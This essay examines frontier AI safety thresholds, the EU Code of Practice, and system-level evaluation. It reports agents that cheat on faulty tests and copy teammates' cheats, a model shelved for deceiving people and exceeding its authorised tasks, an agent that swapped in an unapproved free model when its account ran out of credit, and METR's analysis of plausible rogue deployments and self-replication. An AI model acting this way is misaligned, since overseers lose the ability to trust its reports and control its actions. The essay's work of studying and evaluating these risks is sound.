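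In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind called these levels exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, contains a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if its reasoning makes it so aware of its setting, and so able to get around basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company.

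Two higher levels concern research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

### From autonomy to named capabilities

The policies have mostly moved from autonomy to more specific dangers. OpenAI started with a general autonomy tier, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly had thresholds for replication, itself a specific ability, and replaced them with thresholds for other abilities. The current thresholds also vary in what they rate.

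| Threshold | What the company has to assess |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: misalignment in high-stakes settings | An AI system, its access, and how much people rely on it |
| Anthropic: automated research, by substitution | All the company's models compared with all its researchers |
| Anthropic: automated research, by acceleration | The pace of AI progress and its causes |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | A research agent, or the time between generations of models |
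| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | A model's ability to get around basic oversight |
| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | AI progress at Google after it has used the model |
| Google DeepMind: research automation | A model compared with any one research team |

Of the seven thresholds, the one for stealth and awareness is the easiest to check by testing abilities separately. Google DeepMind says it defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. This is close to the reasoning behind an inability argument. The company treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk.

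By contrast, no test of a single agent could show whether a company's progress has doubled. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come "from systems of models integrated with workflows", not from a model alone. It therefore recommends somewhat weaker protection for the weights at the acceleration level than at the automation level, since a thief would not get the rest of the system. It also allows itself to use its own research progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Attackers who misuse a model may get more out of it than the company's evaluators did, but in AI research the company itself is probably the most skilled user.

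### The missing replication threshold

None of the three policies now has a threshold that an agent would cross just by showing that it can copy out its weights or keep copies of itself running. OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed theirs in early 2025, when agents still failed much of RepliBench. Since then, agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 have succeeded in most attempts to install a working model on a machine they had broken into. Anyone who thinks replication makes every other limit harder to enforce could fairly object that companies dropped the threshold just as agents were approaching it.

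Anthropic argues that its original threshold was too low to justify ASL-3. The tests of complete tasks partly support this, since the agents succeeded in settings easier than those outside the laboratory. A company that imposed expensive safeguards after every such success might spend its effort on the wrong danger. But Anthropic's argument applies only to the levels it first considered, and its current policy does not define a higher level of replication that would require action.

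The newer thresholds cover part of the gap. An AI system that has access to its own weights inside a developer could meet Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings, and Google DeepMind notes that its protections against theft also guard against a model exfiltrating itself. Both the threshold and the protections mainly concern models under the developer's control. An agent that spreads by moving its personality files between hosted models, or a small open-weight model on household devices, could be a serious nuisance without helping much with AI research or sabotaging an AI company.

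OpenAI put replication in a research category partly because evaluation methods were immature. That reason is harder to defend now than in 2025, because evaluators have since run complete copying tasks and measured success at each stage. These tests still provide little evidence about survival against determined defenders, so OpenAI could reasonably keep long-term persistence under research. It could also set a lower threshold that triggers only further tests, as Anthropic did with its checkpoint.

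### Ambiguous thresholds

The thresholds remain hard to interpret even after revision. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic specified the pace of progress. Three months later it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect one. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

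Under this choice, AI can contribute much of a company's research progress without meeting the acceleration threshold. Suppose research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, because the easy ideas had run out, and AI restored it to the old pace. AI would then account for half of the progress, and people at the company might understand much less of the work, but the threshold would not be met. The separate test of whether models could replace the whole research staff might not be met either, since AI can do a great deal of research before it can do all of it.

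Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses the changed definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". He also complains that the August report in effect concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. One argument for the revisions is that a literal reading can defeat a threshold's purpose. Anthropic acknowledged in April that many models already gave "significant help" to makers of novel biological weapons if that phrase included any gain in general productivity. In May it rewrote that threshold to refer to replacing scarce experts. But a company that interprets its own thresholds after seeing the results can also persuade itself that an inconvenient one does not apply.

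*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, similarly criticizes OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement as too permissive, because it requires progress to become five times as fast, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling. The essay also objects that OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months.

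The proposal would give an outside body control over the decision, but the threshold would be of little use as a trigger because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model has reached it. METR considers its current measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, about 20 times that limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

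Google DeepMind's research levels are vague too, since "substantially accelerating" could describe almost any pace above the historical rate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but says the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Outside review would at least reduce the risk that a company interprets vague words in its own favour.

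A developer can also make the exact threshold matter less by adopting a safeguard before it knows whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with its sabotage reports. OpenAI did something similar when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Under that standard, uncertainty about a model's capabilities is a reason to apply safeguards.

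### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview

Tests may play only a small part in a threshold decision, as Anthropic's April 2026 decision on Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic used three main kinds of evidence to determine whether the model had crossed the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic first tested the model on separate, automated research tasks. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that the model exceeded the best human performance on all of them. If it had failed, Anthropic could have argued that it was unable to take over the research. Its success removed that argument but did not show that it could run a research programme. The tasks could also no longer distinguish the model from an even more capable one.

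Anthropic then examined whether progress was speeding up, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures a model's overall ability. According to *Overview*, from the same set of notes, the trend had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times steeper, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. The threshold was a factor of two, so that choice could put the result on either side. Anthropic describes such trends as "highly noisy and backward-looking".

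Most of that range lay above two, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the gains to advances by human researchers. The tests could not show what had caused the gains, so the decision depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement. To check that judgement, an outsider would need to know which ideas had improved the model and how much AI had contributed to each, and companies guard this information closely.

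The third kind of evidence was staff reports, from a survey of 18 employees about how the model affected their work. Anthropic believed that making researchers about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress, because extra effort has diminishing returns. If progress grows in proportion to productivity raised to the power λ, this amounts to assuming that 4^λ is less than 2, or that λ is less than one half. If λ were 0.6, the same gain in productivity would make progress about 2.3 times as fast and put Anthropic over the threshold.

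A survey of 18 people is also a weak basis for such a judgement. Even if the 18 were a random sample and all gave the same answer, up to 15% of their colleagues might disagree (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A larger sample would not help if employees generally misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, on Opus 4.6, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had found that Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

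Anthropic held its conclusion about Mythos Preview "with less confidence than for any prior model" and acknowledged that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgement. It again judged the risk low for a later model, Mythos 5.1. The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) included internal measures of research acceleration and a list of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers. METR (2026) reviewed scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ran a few tests of its own.

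### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met the automated-research threshold, although it did not think any one model had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says with some uncertainty that the model has not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for investors, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current ones. The statements are compatible because the filing assesses the company's progress rather than a particular model.

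The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted figures that it was 1.97, according to Zinner. The uncertainty in such an estimate is surely much larger than the 1.5% gap to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

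Anthropic allows expectations to count, so it can act before the acceleration has happened. Benchmark trends only show faster progress after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that it failed to recognise one past acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers.

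In practice, the threshold mainly affects oversight inside the company. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of its models' alignment. A list of what one agent can do would help little in designing these logs, because they have to cover everything that people and agents do together.

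### Capabilities, propensities and deployment in the EU Code

European regulation takes a wider view of risk than any of the three companies' capability thresholds. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security tells developers of the most advanced models to consider three kinds of risk source:

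- capabilities, such as operating autonomously, evading human oversight, replicating and automating AI research;
- propensities, such as lawlessness, seeking power and resisting changes to a model's goals;
- affordances and other conditions, such as access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could steal the weights.

The list includes replication even though the companies have dropped their separate thresholds for it. The Code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. But it does not specify how good at replication a model must be before a developer has to act. Developers define their own risk tiers, which must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. A company could therefore follow the Code with tiers much like its existing thresholds, as long as its risk assessment also considered the other sources.

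Anthropic's argument about misalignment combines claims about ability, propensity and controls. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which are mostly claims about propensity. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. This is more robust than an argument from inability alone, because a new ability would weaken one part of it without destroying the rest. But the parts are not fully independent, since a model with strong covert capabilities might also be able to hide its propensities during tests.

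OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 depended on the model's propensities. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but instead released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

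No capability tier would have led to this decision. A model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable, and it would then stay in the same tier as its predecessor. If GPT-6.1 Astra had reached a higher tier, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards against what it could do, and OpenAI could have released it once those were adequate. But a customer who gave the agent access to a company's accounts would still have had to worry about how often it exceeded its instructions.

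## Risks that appear only in deployments, groups of agents and companies

OpenAI could find the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model itself, but other harms have no single source. They can arise when agents read one another's work, or when a firm combines one company's model with another company's software and its own employees' accounts. This is the strongest reason to assess the system as a whole, since every part could pass its own test while the combination was still dangerous.

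### When every part works

The argument comes from safety engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software treated these signals as evidence of a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one in which a component fails.

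Her reasoning has three premises:

1. A component test checks whether a part meets the requirements written for that part.
2. Whether a system is safe depends on what its parts do together in a particular environment.
3. The people who write the requirements do not foresee every dangerous combination.

Every part can therefore pass while the system is unsafe. The third premise becomes more plausible as systems grow, because ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, while 256 parts form 32,640.

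Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another that can send email but cannot open the records. Tested alone, each would pass a test for leaking customer data. But if they share a folder, the first could save a summary of the records there and the second could attach it to an email, even if both followed their instructions.

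Component tests can check for a dangerous interaction once people know about it, but people often have to study the whole system to find it. Running the lander's software with the noise from the legs as its input might have saved the lander, but to write that test, somebody had to know already that the noise would reach the software.

Leveson's argument is a weaker objection to inability arguments. If a harm requires an ability that nothing in the system has, no interaction between the parts will cause it. But the evaluator has to look for the ability throughout the system, including in other agents, tools and employees. An interaction may also open a route to the harm that does not require the ability.

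After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, more pessimistically, that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which makes a system more complex. Designers can also separate the parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts how controllers hand over aircraft, and leaves enough space between planes for people to correct mistakes. This makes the system more nearly decomposable, in Simon's terms. A company that stopped its agents from sharing files and accounts would likewise make tests of single agents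 more informative, but the agents would probably be less useful.

### Cheating in groups of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows experimentally how much an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass.

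Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. The agents shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it labelled successful cheats "accepted" and correct code "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

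A test of single agents would have missed most of this. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 cheats independently 7% of the time in the first round. The chance that at least one of an agent's 15 teammates has cheated is 1 − 0.93¹⁵, or about 66%. If agents respond to the record as they did in the experiment, the expected share that cheats in the second round is about 64%, compared with about 22% in a team of four. The single-agent rate is 7% in both cases, so it doesn't show that team size matters.

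In the first round in the real teams, 33% of agents cheated, more than this calculation assumes, although there was nothing in the record yet. Vaid found the cause in one sentence of the team's instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. So part of what looked like a group effect came from the instructions, and a single-agent test with those instructions would have shown this.

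Such a test could also have found much of the contagion if it had included a record with a cheat in it. Vaid ran nearly this test, showing agents a prepared record with a varying number of accepted cheats. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 9% of the agents built on GPT-4.1 cheated, and 17% of those built on gpt-5.6-terra. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 86% and 58%. As with the lander, testing the part alone would have revealed the problem if testers had known what input to give it. They would still have needed to observe a group to learn how far the cheating spreads, because that depends on which agents see each other's work.

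The agents may have copied because they treated the label as permission and because the cheat gave them a method that worked. There is evidence for both explanations. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, though the cheat was still on display. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

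To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with labels, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and did not assign the others to cheat. On one problem, with the honest agents silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

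Behavior also depends heavily on the model. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Fitting code to a bad test is much less serious than copying weights or stealing money, and nobody has shown that agents would imitate those actions as readily. Still, the results undermine the common inference that an agent tested alone will break a rule at the same rate in a team.

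### What developers disclose about deployed agents

Customers can usually find little information on whether anyone has tested the complete agent they are buying. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information on testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only these four have published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the index's *Further Details*.

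The index measures disclosure, so it may understate how much testing takes place, since a firm can test its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. However, developers of nine of the agents had published capability benchmark scores, often without safety results, and confidentiality alone does not easily explain that difference.

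Another reason for the silence is that often no single company controls the whole agent. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their developers did not make the model. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the templates and connections, and the customer decides which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Each company might test its own part responsibly while no one tests the combination, which is the situation Leveson warns about.

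This dependence on three families of models lets evaluators learn something about many products by studying a few models, but it also means that those products can share a fault. If agents built on the same model all tend to copy an accepted cheat, replacing one vendor's agent with another's may not stop the copying.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The index excludes agents that companies use only internally. At an AI company, these agents may run on models more capable than any available to the public, and they work close to the model weights and to large amounts of computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines these agents and is the fullest attempt so far to assess companies instead of models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave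 METR confidential information about how they used AI and how fast their models were improving.

METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own although no person has approved it or knows about it. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
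- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR does not report that any rogue deployment occurred. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video about the findings, overstates the conclusion when it first presents it by leaving out "plausibly".

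To assess agents' motives, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations and relied more on incidents. It graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how much it had tried to conceal. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

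80,000 Hours gives an example of how an agent's circumstances can create a motive. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to solve a problem using GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scoring program checked only the output, found a free model online and used that instead. An evaluator who had topped up the account would not have seen this behaviour. Agents inside a company often work under such limits, so a shortage of computing power could give them a reason to take more.

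An agent's opportunity depends largely on its permissions, which a test of ability doesn't measure. Many technology workers let an agent use all their permissions without asking them for approval, so it may be able to start cloud jobs as they can. Access to the model weights was harder to get. As of May 2026, two people had to approve it at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours.

Opportunity also changes which abilities an agent needs. Inside its employer's cloud, an agent can skip the identity check that stopped models in RepliBench, but it may have to deceive a second employee to obtain the weights. A company assessment adds to the component tests mainly by showing which abilities matter at that company.

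### Why "means" still depends on capability tests

Means, motive and opportunity are also separate parts of the assessment, and the risk arises only when all three are present. METR's most reassuring finding concerns only means. METR concluded that the agents could not make a rogue deployment robust because they lacked the necessary skills. It based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public evidence of how AI performs in real work. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

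Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the agents could easily check their own progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In an experiment that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. An overall score based mostly on software tasks would have overstated this agent's ability to support itself.

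Evidence about means is getting harder to obtain. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged, based partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. If tests can no longer show that agents lack the means, a company will have to show that they lack the motive or the opportunity, which is harder for outsiders to check.

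### How independent the assessors are

METR's report lists the ways the companies could have influenced it. They had no right to approve the final text, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any participant could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and left. Participants could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

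METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected its decisions. It was slow to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main findings. It stands by its conclusions. The omissions probably matter more for identifying the company with the worst problem than for judging whether the industry has one.

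Evaluators have since gained closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all safety-relevant material because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets outsiders study it and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it cannot veto their conclusions.

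OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the rules for financial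 auditors.

METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. Gyges is right that this leaves METR in a weaker position than a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot dismiss. Evaluators without authority can still disagree in public, as METR did in November over whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed its research threshold.

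Even evaluators with close access cannot always settle a question. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it saw extensive confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on the undisclosed evidence.

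### Cost, repetition and repairs

Assessing a whole company takes a lot of money and expert time. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a near-term risk of loss of control (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on more than 21,000 benchmark runs, though the two sums are not directly comparable because METR's would cover staff and several companies. Even so, repeating a company assessment for every new version of a model would be too expensive.

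The results also go out of date quickly. METR examined a four-week period that ended on 16 March and published its results in May, when it already expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Another group could not easily reproduce the first round, because the models and documents were confidential and the conclusion rested on judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

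Another objection to assessing the system as a whole is that the verdict does not show what to repair. "Small rogue deployments are plausible" could be a reason to restrict permissions, change how a company trains its models or investigate more incidents, without favouring any of them. METR's three headings help a little because they separate problems with the model from problems with its surroundings, but a failed component test is usually more specific.

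A specific diagnosis can still lead to the wrong repair. Leveson's book recounts how a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to prevent that one error. An AI company could make the same mistake if it retrained the agent that copied a cheat but kept the automatic check that had accepted the cheat.

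Some studies of groups identify what to change, because the researcher can alter one feature at a time. In Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate cheated and no honest teammate gave a warning. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Managers will not remove safeguards at random from a real company to see what happens, but they could run such experiments on a copy of its agents' working environment.
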